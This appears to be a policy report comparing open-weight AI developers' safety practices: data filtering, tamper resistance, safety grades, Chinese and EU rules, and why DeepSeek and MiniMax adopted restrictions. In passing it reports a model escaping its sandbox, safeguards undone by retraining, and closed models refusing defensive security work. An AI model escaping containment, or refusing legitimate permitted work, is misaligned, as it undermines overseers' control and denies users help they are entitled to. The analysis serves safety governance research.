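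The filter first searches each document for technical terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to raise concern and pass without further checks. A small classifier then screens the rest for documents to remove. Because the classifier processes so few documents, filtering used only about 0.83% of the computing power needed to train the model.

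The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word search caught, including a lot of harmless biology. That was 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase. A milder version used the classifier in the final phase of training and removed 4.96% of that phase's documents, compared with 9.36% for the strictest version.

The filtered models did poorly on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats, but the team saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of biology text. When safeguards were instead added after the main training, they failed with less than a tenth as much retraining.

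An attack with 300 million tokens uses about 1/1,800 of the 550 billion tokens in the model's original training. When the training data has been filtered, an attacker has to teach the model the missing subject, which is harder than removing refusals but far cheaper than building a new model. The well-funded attacker in OpenAI's study of gpt-oss could afford a much larger attack on a model of this size.

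O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering also didn't stop their models from using dangerous knowledge that came with the prompt, for instance from a search tool. Adding a safeguard that disrupts harmful processing helped, but no defence they tested withstood retraining and outside information together. This is a serious weakness because people now routinely connect models to the web.

It is also unclear whether the method works for the largest models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights as the models in the experiment. Casper and colleagues suggest that larger models may need stricter filtering because they learn more from each example, and that a model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless documents. A developer may discover that the filtering was inadequate only at the end of a long training run, and would then have to start again.

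The poor result of OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss is a reason for caution about filtering. One likely reason for that result is that OpenAI left about half of the material in several biology-related datasets, and a model can learn a fact from half the documents that mention it. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, deliberately removed too much. But the models also differ greatly in size and training, and Casper and colleagues note that developers rarely publish how much they filtered, so nobody can make a precise comparison.

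### Which developers protect the weights

Judging by what they publish, developers filter training data more than they train models to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues found no reports of training against tampering for any of the model families they reviewed. Alibaba and Google wrote only briefly about choosing training data for safety, so they are at about level 2 (written down) for data filtering. OpenAI is at level 3 because it described how it filtered gpt-oss's training data and published the disappointing result. Meta hasn't shown that its extra safety training for Muse Spark Open survives retraining.

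A developer has good reasons to hesitate to filter its training data. It has to decide before the most expensive part of training, when it doesn't yet know how capable the model will be. Filtering also removes some legitimate biology knowledge that researchers and drug companies would pay for. The developer can instead train a classifier after the model is finished, and releasing the classifier doesn't make the model less useful.

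Filtering is even harder for cyberattacks, the area where open-weight models have recently advanced fastest. Defenders and attackers look for the same software flaws, and a model must understand code to be useful to programmers. Casper and colleagues list how to separate offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question. MiniMax's reduced version of M4 could become an early practical test.

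## Western and Chinese open-weight developers compared

A developer's nationality doesn't fully explain whether it has adopted safety practices. Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, and American companies wrote most of the published safety frameworks. But a panel of experts that graded nine AI companies in 2026 gave its lowest score to Mistral, a French company that operates under the EU's AI Act.

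### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers 37 indicators in six areas. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. It gathered evidence up to 3 June, mostly from the companies' published documents. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best, from F (0 points) to A+ (4.3 points). A company's overall score is its average across the six areas.

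| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

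Western companies do better on average, but only because of the top three. The other three Western companies (Meta, xAI and Mistral) average 0.77, and the three Chinese ones average 0.74.

Mistral ranks below all three Chinese companies, though not mainly because of the practices discussed here. It trails Z.ai by an average of 0.55 points per area, or 3.3 points in total across the six areas. About half of that gap comes from "current harms", where Z.ai got a C- (1.7 points) and Mistral got an F (roughly zero). This area includes safety benchmarks, past incidents and military use, and the panel found Mistral's benchmark results poor. Mistral and the Chinese companies all failed in risk assessment.

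The panel graded risk assessment on each company's flagship model. The three downloadable flagships (DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3) all got an F. The institute found no mention of biological or cyber risk tests for V4 or Mistral Large 3. Z.ai ran its final safety evaluations on the released version of GLM-5, but the institute found no details of them. The GLM-5 technical report gives a score of 43.2% on CyberGym, the benchmark of known software flaws, but presents it as a measure of skill rather than risk.

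The grades for OpenAI, Google and Meta are based on closed models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the original Muse Spark), so they don't cover gpt-oss, Gemma or Muse Spark Open.

### How far to trust the grades

Some of the indicators reflect the institute's own agenda. One of the 37 indicators records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it is safe. Another records whether the company answered the institute's survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer it, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reports. A company could do badly on both indicators and still test its models carefully.

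The experts had no fixed weights for the indicators, and not every expert graded every area. Small differences in score, such as the 0.01 points between Z.ai and Alibaba, are therefore not meaningful. Larger differences, such as the one between Google DeepMind and Z.ai, are more reliable. The institute also reports OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text.

The grades depend on public evidence, which is their biggest limit. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell a company that does little from one that publishes little. This matters most for Chinese companies, which may report to their government rather than publicly. The grades also penalise open weights directly, since one indicator measures whether a company stops fine-tuning from disabling its safeguards.

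The grades leave out some important developers and events. Moonshot and MiniMax have no grades because the institute chose companies partly from a leaderboard dated 11 April 2026, before Kimi K3 and M4 came out. DeepSeek received its F for frameworks six months before its December policy.

The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a red line. Some had made the pause depend on what competitors do. DeepSeek's release tiers also depend on competitors, so closed and open developers have become more alike on this point.

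### What the Chinese rules cover

China regulates AI more heavily than the United States does, but mostly for a different purpose. Its binding national rules, including the 2023 measures on generative AI services, apply to companies that offer AI to the public. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, these companies must:

- file their algorithms with the authorities
- carry out a security assessment before launch
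- label AI-generated content
- keep records of where their training data came from
- make their models refuse certain requests.

Penalties under China's national rules include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, suspension of the service and removal from app stores. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, explains how to do the security assessment and is officially voluntary, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has met its binding duties.

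China's rules for domestically hosted AI services are strongest on political content. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes these rules as unusually well developed, especially on censorship and monitoring. Webster also points out that Mandarin generally uses the same word for "safety" and "security", so a Chinese "safety assessment" may have little to do with biological weapons.

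Catastrophic risk appears mainly in documents that nobody enforces:

| Rule or document | Legal force | Main concern | Does it reach downloadable weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for generative AI services | binding | content, labelling and data | only indirectly |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | voluntary, but regulators rely on it | how to assess a service | only indirectly |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | guidance | a broad range, including weapons and loss of control | it could, but without enforcement |
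| Shanghai draft standard on model evaluation | draft | dangerous capabilities, with required tests for cyberattacks | not yet in force |
| Local rules on high-risk applications | binding in some cities | risk assessment and ethics review | they focus on applications |

The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 comes closest to a Western safety framework. It recommends regular safety tests and checks for loss of control, and lists nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons as areas of concern. A developer could apply all of this to a model before publishing its weights. But the framework is guidance, and the institute found no binding national rule that addresses frontier risks or specifies how to assess them.

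The Shanghai draft is more specific. It lists malicious software, help with biological or chemical weapons, deception, self-replication and self-improvement as possible dangerous capabilities. But it would require tests only for cyber-related abilities, such as writing malicious code, phishing and finding exploitable flaws.

Ethics review is less developed as a check on releasing weights. Some local rules require it for high-risk applications, and national ethics documents set out general principles. Shenzhen also requires advance risk assessment of high-risk applications, but its regulation doesn't apply to models from Z.ai in Beijing or from Alibaba and DeepSeek in Zhejiang. The clearest case of ethics review applied to weights is DeepSeek's own policy, which requires an ethics committee to approve the release of its stronger models.

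The binding rules mostly don't cover downloaded models because they apply to whoever provides a service. Someone who runs GLM-5.3 on a private server abroad isn't using a Chinese service. The rules still affect downloaded models somewhat. Webster notes that Chinese models have a degree of political discipline built into their weights, and a developer that trains a model to avoid forbidden topics on its website will usually publish weights with the same training. No binding rule creates a similar incentive to remove knowledge of dangerous viruses.

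Beijing could also intervene without a specific rule. Webster has no doubt that it could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, and concludes that officials didn't see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as unacceptable risks. In July 2026 Xi Jinping encouraged open source in a speech that also called for "security and controllability" and better protection against loss of control. Webster reads this as a tension that the government hasn't resolved.

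He doubts that fear of dissidents would trigger a ban, because the best models need expensive hardware and the state already monitors the platforms where people could reach a large audience. He finds cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. Western governments would recognise this as a reason to restrict weights.

Domestic rules also can't explain the differences between Chinese companies. DeepSeek scored about half as much as Alibaba and Z.ai, which operate under the same national rules.

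### Mistral under EU law

EU law addresses catastrophic risk directly, and its rules for models with systemic risk apply even if the weights are published. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that, since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It adds that developers still largely decide for themselves what counts as safe and when to stop testing.

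The European Commission lists Mistral as a signatory of the Code of Practice, along with Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax aren't on the list. The Code's safety chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, so it covers Mistral's models only if they are classified that way.

Mistral classifies Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, as a "General Purpose AI Model", without mentioning systemic risk, and offers a package of documentation. This suggests that the company doesn't think the safety chapter applies to the model.

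Its successor, Mistral Large 4, is a harder case. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. If each chip managed about $10^{15}$ useful operations per second, a rough but reasonable figure for this hardware, the time needed to reach the EU's threshold would be

$$\frac{10^{25}}{3{,}800\times 10^{15}}\approx 2.6\times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 30 days. A flagship model could easily take longer than that to train, so Mistral Large 4 may well count as a model with systemic risk. In that case Mistral would owe the AI Office a safety framework, which the public might not be able to read. The Future of Life Institute found no public framework by June 2026, and Mistral has apparently not published one since.

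Mistral tested the new model before releasing the weights. It opened a preview on its own servers on 6 October and said that cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities would red-team a version with less moderation and stronger cyber capabilities. It had released the weights by 29 October, when Euronews published *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026). But on the first day of the preview, Mistral had already announced a deadline for releasing the weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

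When it released Mistral Large 4, Mistral highlighted one safety result, a 96.6% refusal rate on malicious cyber requests from three public benchmarks. For other open models, Mistral reported 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3, 84% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. A developer's nationality is a poor guide here too, since two Chinese models refused more of these requests than Google's did. Like any refusal rate, these figures no longer apply once someone retrains the model.

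Mistral also advertises that the model will do security work. The preview scored 82% on a test of reproducing and then patching real software flaws, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored close to zero because they refused. Mistral argues, fairly, that such refusals get in the way of defenders. But reproducing a flaw is also useful to an attacker, so the score is also evidence of a dangerous capability.

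Other Mistral documents provide little of the missing information. The November 2025 version of Mistral's *Usage Policy* doesn't apply to the company's open-source models. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes the company as saying "We do not communicate on our training datasets", so outsiders can't tell whether Mistral removed dangerous material from them.

Mistral therefore stays at level 1 (promised) for frameworks. Mistral Large 4 is at level 2 (written down) for testing, because Mistral described its red-teaming but doesn't appear to have published the results.

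### The developers side by side

The table uses the five levels of uptake, from 0 (none) to 4 (shown to have changed a release). "1, rest unknown" means the developer made a relevant promise, but it is unclear from the evidence whether it went further. The last column covers only downloadable classifiers.

| Developer and model | Safety framework | Dangerous capability tests | Release report | Safety classifier |
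|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark Open | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Google, Gemma | 2 | 1, rest unknown | 1, rest unknown | 3 |
| Nvidia, Nemotron | 2 | 1, rest unknown | 1, rest unknown | 3 |
| Mistral, Large 4 | 1 | 2 | 1, rest unknown | 3 |
| DeepSeek, V4 Pro (August) | 2 | 3 | 2 | unknown |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 0 | unknown | unknown | unknown |
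| Z.ai, GLM-5 series | 1 | 2 | 1 | unknown |
| MiniMax, M4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | unknown |

Alibaba scores 1 for tests and reporting because it signed China's 2024 industry commitments. MiniMax scores 3 for reporting because it disclosed what M4 could do in cyberattacks, although it may have said much less about other risks. M4's weights had not been released as of early December, so MiniMax's row could change.

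Meta's row may be too favorable. According to the Future of Life Institute's evidence, Meta found that the original Muse Spark, a closed model, reached "high" risk for chemical and biological weapons without safeguards and "moderate or lower" risk with them. Muse Spark Open, which Lambert thinks is a retrained model from the same series, may also have been high risk before its safety training. Meta's full evaluation report should show whether it was.

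### Region or closed models?

A developer's region and whether its flagship model is closed predict about equally well whether it has a written safety framework. Four of the five Western developers in the table have one, compared with one of the five Chinese developers, so guessing by region is correct for eight of the ten. Meta, OpenAI and Google have closed flagships, and all three have frameworks. Of the other seven developers, only Nvidia and DeepSeek have frameworks, so guessing by closed flagship is also correct for eight. That falls to seven if Alibaba counts as having a closed flagship because it has kept some of its largest models, such as Qwen3-Max, on its own service.

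Region is a weaker predictor of testing. Excluding developers whose level is unknown, two of three Western developers and two of four Chinese ones have reached level 3 or higher. Both developers with closed flagships have done so, compared with two of the other five. The two Chinese developers that did so, DeepSeek and MiniMax, reached this level only in the last two months, so region would have looked like a much better predictor in the summer of 2026.

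Having a leading closed model is therefore only a slightly better predictor overall. Selling some closed models isn't enough, as Mistral and Alibaba show. A closed flagship doesn't guarantee good practice either, since xAI has one and failed the Index.

The three developers with closed flagships are all American, so the table can't fully separate the effect of nationality from the effect of releasing open weights. IBM helps a little to separate them, because it is American, has an open-weight flagship and was missing from METR's list of companies with safety frameworks. But IBM also wrote more about risk than almost any other company in Stanford's transparency index.

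Meta is the most useful case because it changed its approach while staying in the same country. It did not publicly apply its framework to Llama 4 but did apply it to Muse Spark Open, and between the two its flagship became a closed model. But new laws took effect over the same period, so the move to closed models may not explain the change.

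## Why open-weight developers adopted the practices

In most cases, an open-weight developer's adoption of a practice is as hard to explain as Meta's. Closed developers began writing safety frameworks in 2023, so an open-weight developer that writes one now will almost always be doing so after them, whatever its reasons.

The timing of adoption is more useful for working out why a developer adopted a practice when combined with the developer's wording and which competitors adopted the same practice, because each possible cause would produce a different pattern.

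| Possible cause | Expected timing | Expected wording | Expected adopters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign law that covers the developer | around a legal deadline | the law's own terms and required parts | developers active in that market |
| International pledges and peer example | soon after a pledge or a rival's move | close to rivals' documents | signatories first |
| Shared templates and go-betweens | after the template appears | borrowed categories | developers that work with the template's writers |
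| Chinese government signals | after speeches or new rules | official vocabulary | most Chinese developers at about the same time |
| Customers and investors | around big contracts or funding rounds | reassurance, outside test results | developers that sell to large institutions |
| US threats of sanctions | soon after a threat | answers to American complaints | the threatened companies |
| The developer's own model | after a worrying test | specific findings | whoever has the most dangerous model |

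Several causes can work together. For example, a template can explain why a policy looks the way it does, but not why the company wanted a policy.

### What DeepSeek gives as its reason

The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that DeepSeek opens its December 2026 policy by saying that models have become much more capable and that, according to a growing body of research, the most advanced ones may already pose risks with "systemic consequences". 刘, writing for the business outlet Yicai, says the policy aims to manage these risks while keeping the value of open source. DeepSeek doesn't name a law, a government, a customer or a rival as its reason in either account, and it doesn't seem to have done so anywhere else.

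DeepSeek's silence about outside pressure is weak evidence that there was none, since the company may prefer not to mention it. When it published its earlier document on how it trains its models, it gave users' right to know and the prevention of misuse as its reasons. But Chow notes in *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* that the document appeared as Beijing was tightening its oversight of the industry.

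DeepSeek's stated reason also fits its current models poorly. Concordia AI had just found V4 Pro less dangerous than the best open and closed models in all five areas it tested. DeepSeek therefore wrote its strictest rules for models it hadn't released, perhaps because it expects its next one to be much stronger.

### European words in a Chinese policy

"Systemic risk" is the EU's term. The AI Act ties it to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and DeepSeek applies its policy to risks from "high-impact dual-use capabilities". DeepSeek's four risk areas (cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation and loss of control) also match the four that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must assess, except that the Code adds radiological and nuclear weapons.

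EU law could give DeepSeek a direct reason to adopt safety practices, because the AI Act also covers foreign companies that offer their models in the EU. AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) describes the penalties as massive fines or even bans.

But the timing of DeepSeek's policy doesn't fit well with a response to EU law. The Commission's power to enforce these rules began on 2 August 2026, and companies responding to a legal deadline usually act before it. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that OpenAI had explained by 31 July how its safety work matches the Code. DeepSeek published its policy four months after the deadline and hasn't signed the Code.

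The structure of DeepSeek's policy only partly matches EU requirements. The Code asks developers to assign responsibility for the oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance of systemic risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that developers must describe this division in their safety frameworks. DeepSeek's ethics committee provides oversight, and its separation of evaluators from release managers resembles the monitoring role. The policy has no clear equivalent of assurance, which in other industries usually means internal audit. DeepSeek also relies on expert judgement where the Code calls for measurable tiers of risk. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* warns that organisations covered by the AI Act may still have to test DeepSeek's models themselves. DeepSeek would probably have followed the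 Code more closely if it had written the policy mainly to satisfy EU regulators.

### Concordia as a go-between

DeepSeek could also have picked up the European terms from Concordia, the Beijing organisation it hired to test V4 Pro. Concordia called the test a "systemic risk assessment" and published the results a week before DeepSeek's policy came out. In 2026 the EU's AI Office had chosen Concordia as one of 20 organisations for a workshop on how qualified and independent a model's outside evaluators should be, so Concordia already knew the European approach well (the Commission's report on the workshop is *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

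Concordia also co-wrote the Chinese framework whose red-line categories DeepSeek reportedly uses. This is the most specific sign of Concordia's influence in the policy, because a company is unlikely to choose the same red lines as another document by accident. The pattern of adopters is also consistent with that influence. Z.ai worked with Concordia on its guidance for open-weight developers in November 2026, and DeepSeek published its policy in December.

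If this account is right, pressure on closed developers indirectly influenced DeepSeek. Western companies and the governments that pressed them developed the idea of thresholds, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia turned it into a Chinese template, and DeepSeek adapted parts of that template for its own releases. DeepSeek's rules on testing without filters and on approving weights separately address problems that closed developers don't have, so DeepSeek or its advisers must have developed those rules themselves.

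This still doesn't explain DeepSeek's motive. As far as is known, no leading Chinese company based its own rules on version 1 of the Chinese framework for more than a year after it became available in July 2025.

### Pledges and the convergence argument

Singer of the Carnegie Endowment made the strongest early case for international influence on 28 January 2025. He argued that Chinese and Western developers were quietly converging on similar promises even though their governments had agreed on very little. Counting the Seoul and Chinese commitments, most companies building powerful generative models had promised to look for severe threats and be open about what their models could do.

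Singer also thought the Chinese safety commitments of December 2024 might be a step towards the Seoul ones, because China often launches a domestic version of an international idea before it joins the international one. In Singer's view, it does this because a policy with Chinese roots has more lasting legitimacy at home. For example, China announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI safety summit, in November 2023. Singer hoped that more Chinese companies would sign the Seoul commitments at the Paris summit and publish frameworks alongside Western companies.

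Only a little of this happened on schedule. MiniMax and 01.ai joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025. China also formed a counterpart to the Western AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces this counterpart to a small group of Chinese scientists who began to worry about AI safety in the late 2010s. International meetings such as Bletchley helped make their concern respectable, but economic growth was a higher policy priority. As of December 2025, METR's list of companies with safety frameworks still included no Chinese companies.

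Almost two years later, DeepSeek's policy supports part of Singer's argument, because it combines Chinese red lines with categories familiar in the West. But it is weak evidence that the pledges drove adoption. Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai all promised a framework under the Seoul commitments but hadn't published one, according to METR's December 2025 count. DeepSeek never made that promise, yet it now has a framework. If signing were the main cause, the signatories should have published first. Four companies are too few for a firm conclusion, but the promises clearly didn't lead these three signatories to publish quickly.

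The example of closed developers is harder to rule out as a reason. 刘 discusses DeepSeek's policy alongside two events from the month before. OpenAI described pausing the training of internal models to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a speed limit on AI that improves itself. These events might have encouraged DeepSeek to publish, but they probably came too late to have started the work, because DeepSeek must have commissioned Concordia's test of its August model before the results appeared on 26 November.

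DeepSeek also didn't copy the most relevant practice of its closed competitors, OpenAI's test of a maliciously retrained model.

### Signals from Beijing

DeepSeek's ethics committee seems to follow a Chinese regulatory model. China's trial measures on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, require such a committee to have at least seven members, including a chair and vice-chairs. DeepSeek's committee fits this description, and its full name includes the same phrase, "science and technology ethics". The measures require organisations that do ethically sensitive AI research to set up a committee, but not to rank models by tier or hold back weights. DeepSeek seems to have given a new job to a type of body that Chinese rules already recognised.

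It is unclear whether Beijing meant to endorse open-weight models whatever the risk. Some observers read Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech that way, but Webster disagreed the following month. Xi has paired development with security since at least 2014, and China's 2023 rules for generative AI commit the state to giving them equal emphasis. The speech's phrase about open source goes back to a 2017 plan, written before today's language models existed.

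Webster thinks the Chinese government hasn't decided how to balance openness and control, but lists good reasons for it to keep open-weight models available for download. The models put Chinese technology into products around the world and may bring customers to Chinese cloud services. They help start-ups attract money and staff, and they undercut the high prices of American closed models. Other people can also run them on their own computers, so the models reach users whom Chinese companies, short of advanced chips, would struggle to serve. The drawback is the risk of cyberattacks on Chinese interests.

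Developers have reason to be careful when the government is undecided, because they can't be sure what it will allow. DeepSeek's policy keeps open release as the default but adds a way to stop the release of the most dangerous models, which gives Beijing some openness and some control. The policy might also make a stricter official rule less likely. This motive is plausible, but neither DeepSeek nor the government has publicly confirmed it.

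A direct government order would probably have left clearer evidence. Z.ai, Tencent, DeepSeek and MiniMax all delayed releasing weights, arranged outside tests or wrote rules between August and early December 2026, so they could have been responding to the same signal. But their measures differ a lot, and Moonshot went ahead in October with a fixed date for releasing its weights. State media have since approved of the measures. In the Global Times, Ma describes the steps by DeepSeek and MiniMax as an effort to balance innovation and security. Because this approval came afterwards, it shows that the measures suit the government but doesn't show that the government asked for them.

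### Customers, investors and Washington

Customers had reasons to ask DeepSeek for evidence of safety. *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that EU agencies were evaluating these models on secure infrastructure in October 2026. Later that month, *Fears grow over companies’ use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reported that regulators feared companies were taking on serious risks by adopting cheap Chinese tools, sometimes without knowing it. An independent test and a statement in each model card would help a buyer who has to justify choosing DeepSeek.

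Customer pressure doesn't explain the whole policy. A business worried about confidential data gains little from a rule about biological weapons, and a customer that wants to run DeepSeek's best model on its own machines could be worse off under the L3 rule.

In September 2025, Digitimes quoted Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a Singapore nonprofit, on why American companies publish risk reports and Chinese ones mostly don't. She said American companies use the reports partly to help raise money, while Chinese companies tend to keep quiet because a model that looks risky has trouble winning over regulators and investors. DeepSeek nevertheless let Concordia publish the shutdown results the week after a Yicai headline mentioned 31 backers of a very large DeepSeek funding round. Investors may have become less nervous about risk by late 2026, or DeepSeek may have thought that showing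 control over a risk would reassure them, but there is no direct evidence for either explanation.

American pressure is the weakest of the explanations. The United States has banned DeepSeek from federal systems, and several states have followed. *Deepseek-Verbot* (2026), an analysis by the German consultancy ctsd, lists the grounds as data privacy, possible access by the Chinese authorities and doubts about the training data. A policy on weapons and loss of control addresses none of these concerns. No public threat of sanctions seems to have been based on missing safety tests, and DeepSeek hasn't cited any such threat.

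### MiniMax and the danger in its own model

MiniMax's restrictions on M4 are easier to explain because Antipov reports that they followed from the company's own test results. Their timing, their details and the choice of which abilities to restrict all support this explanation.

Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the GLM-5.3 weights is similar, since the company had trained that model to find software flaws. The apparent exception is Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro was the most capable open-weight model when it came out. But general ability is different from hacking ability, and the British and American institutes had found the earlier Kimi K3 far behind the top American models at hacking, so Moonshot may not have had a comparable warning from its own tests.

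Foreign law might also have given MiniMax something to think about. According to MiniMax's launch announcement, M4 uses 66 billion of its 2.74 trillion weights for each token, and its reinforcement learning took 20% as much computing as its initial training. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active weight per token. If $T$ is the number of tokens in the initial training, M4 passes the EU's threshold for systemic risk when

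$$1.2\times 6\times(66\times 10^{9})\times T>10^{25},$$

or when $T$ is more than about 21 trillion. Alibaba trained Qwen 3 on about 36 trillion tokens, so M4 could easily be over the line.

MiniMax published no framework and offered the strongest cyber version of its model only to approved institutions in China. These choices would do nothing to satisfy the EU and little to reassure the US government. They fit better with a wish to restrict a useful and dangerous tool to users the Chinese government trusts.

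The solution resembles Anthropic's restricted launch of Mythos Preview eight months earlier and may have been influenced by it. Even if the test results were the reason for acting, the method could have come from Anthropic.

Commercial motives could also explain the publicity and the delay. A frightening test result is good advertising. In the same announcement, MiniMax placed M4 at the frontier of Chinese and open-source models, and a story about a model that escaped its sandbox supports that image. Keeping the weights private for a few weeks also sends paying customers to MiniMax's own service. But these motives don't explain well why MiniMax would make the public version worse at something. The danger it found remains the best explanation for that.

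### Should governments regulate downloads directly?

Safety practices have spread slowly, which is an argument for rules that apply to downloadable weights. METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and about three years later DeepSeek became the first leading Chinese developer to write its own. But open-weight models trail closed ones in capability by months. If governments wait for these practices to spread by example, developers may release several generations of downloadable models first.

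MiniMax and Z.ai complicate this argument because they held back weights even though no known rule required it. Developers may become more careful as their models become more dangerous. But this caution depends on good testing, because a company that never looks for a danger won't hold back weights over it. A law could require the test even if it left the release decision to the developer.

Laws also have limits that voluntary practice doesn't. California's framework requirement covers only companies with large total revenues, and a developer that gives its weights away may earn too little for it to apply. The EU has little power over a company that does no business in Europe, and an open-weight developer may have little European business to lose. Neither California nor the EU can recall weights that people have copied. The Chinese government has more power over the strongest open-weight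 developers than any Western government does, so its undecided balance between openness and control is especially important.

### How open competition could weaken closed developers' pledges

Open-weight developers also influence closed ones. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened the pledges to pause that the Future of Life Institute's panel examined, and the companies' own documents help explain why.

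Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the careful ones lose the chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind wrote in the 2025 version of its framework that its measures would protect society only if other developers offered similar protection, and that whether it adopted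 them might depend on whether others did.

Meta removed the words "stop development" from its rule for critical models but didn't add a clause about rivals. Competitors' releases can still indirectly affect whether Meta rates a model critical, because the rating can depend on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a threat.

Anthropic's argument has some force, and a simple model shows where. Suppose that a closed developer could release a dangerous new capability today and that its nearest rival will reach the same level in $L$ days. If the developer pauses for $T$ days, the world gets the capability later by

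$$\min(T,L)\ \text{days}.$$

If a developer's lead $L$ is 93 days, the gap measured for Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2026, a 60-day pause delays the danger by 60 days. A 180-day pause delays it by only 93 days, because the rival has caught up by then, and the other 87 days hold the developer back without delaying the danger further. As open models catch up, $L$ shrinks and so does the benefit of a long pause. An open-weight rival makes this worse because its developer can't enforce any filters on the released model.

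The model leaves out two things that favour pausing. Open-weight developers learn from closed models, partly by training on their answers, so a pause at the frontier may slow them too. A pause that produces better safeguards also has value even if a rival has already released its model, because many people will keep using the closed one.

Open-weight developers also may not be the rivals that matter most. The companies wrote these clauses about other developers in general. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are usually closer to one another than to the best downloadable model, so for each of them $L$ probably depends mainly on another closed company. Competition from open-weight developers would then add to existing pressure.

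If open releases do add to the pressure on closed developers, the two sides could loosen each other's rules while each follows its own policy. DeepSeek sets its L3 boundary by the leading closed models. If an open release led a closed developer to launch a stronger model with weaker safeguards, that launch would raise the boundary. DeepSeek could then publish a stronger model under its L2 rules, which would give the closed developer another reason to weaken its safeguards.

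Recent events don't yet fit this picture. 刘 reports that OpenAI paused training and that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to gain time for safeguards. If the delay carries through to the release and rivals keep their pace, Anthropic will lose about two-thirds of a 93-day lead. It chose to delay after giving up its firmer promise to pause, which suggests that a weaker pledge doesn't always mean weaker behaviour. But outsiders could have held the company to the old promise, whereas a voluntary delay depends on how much ground its leaders think they can give up.
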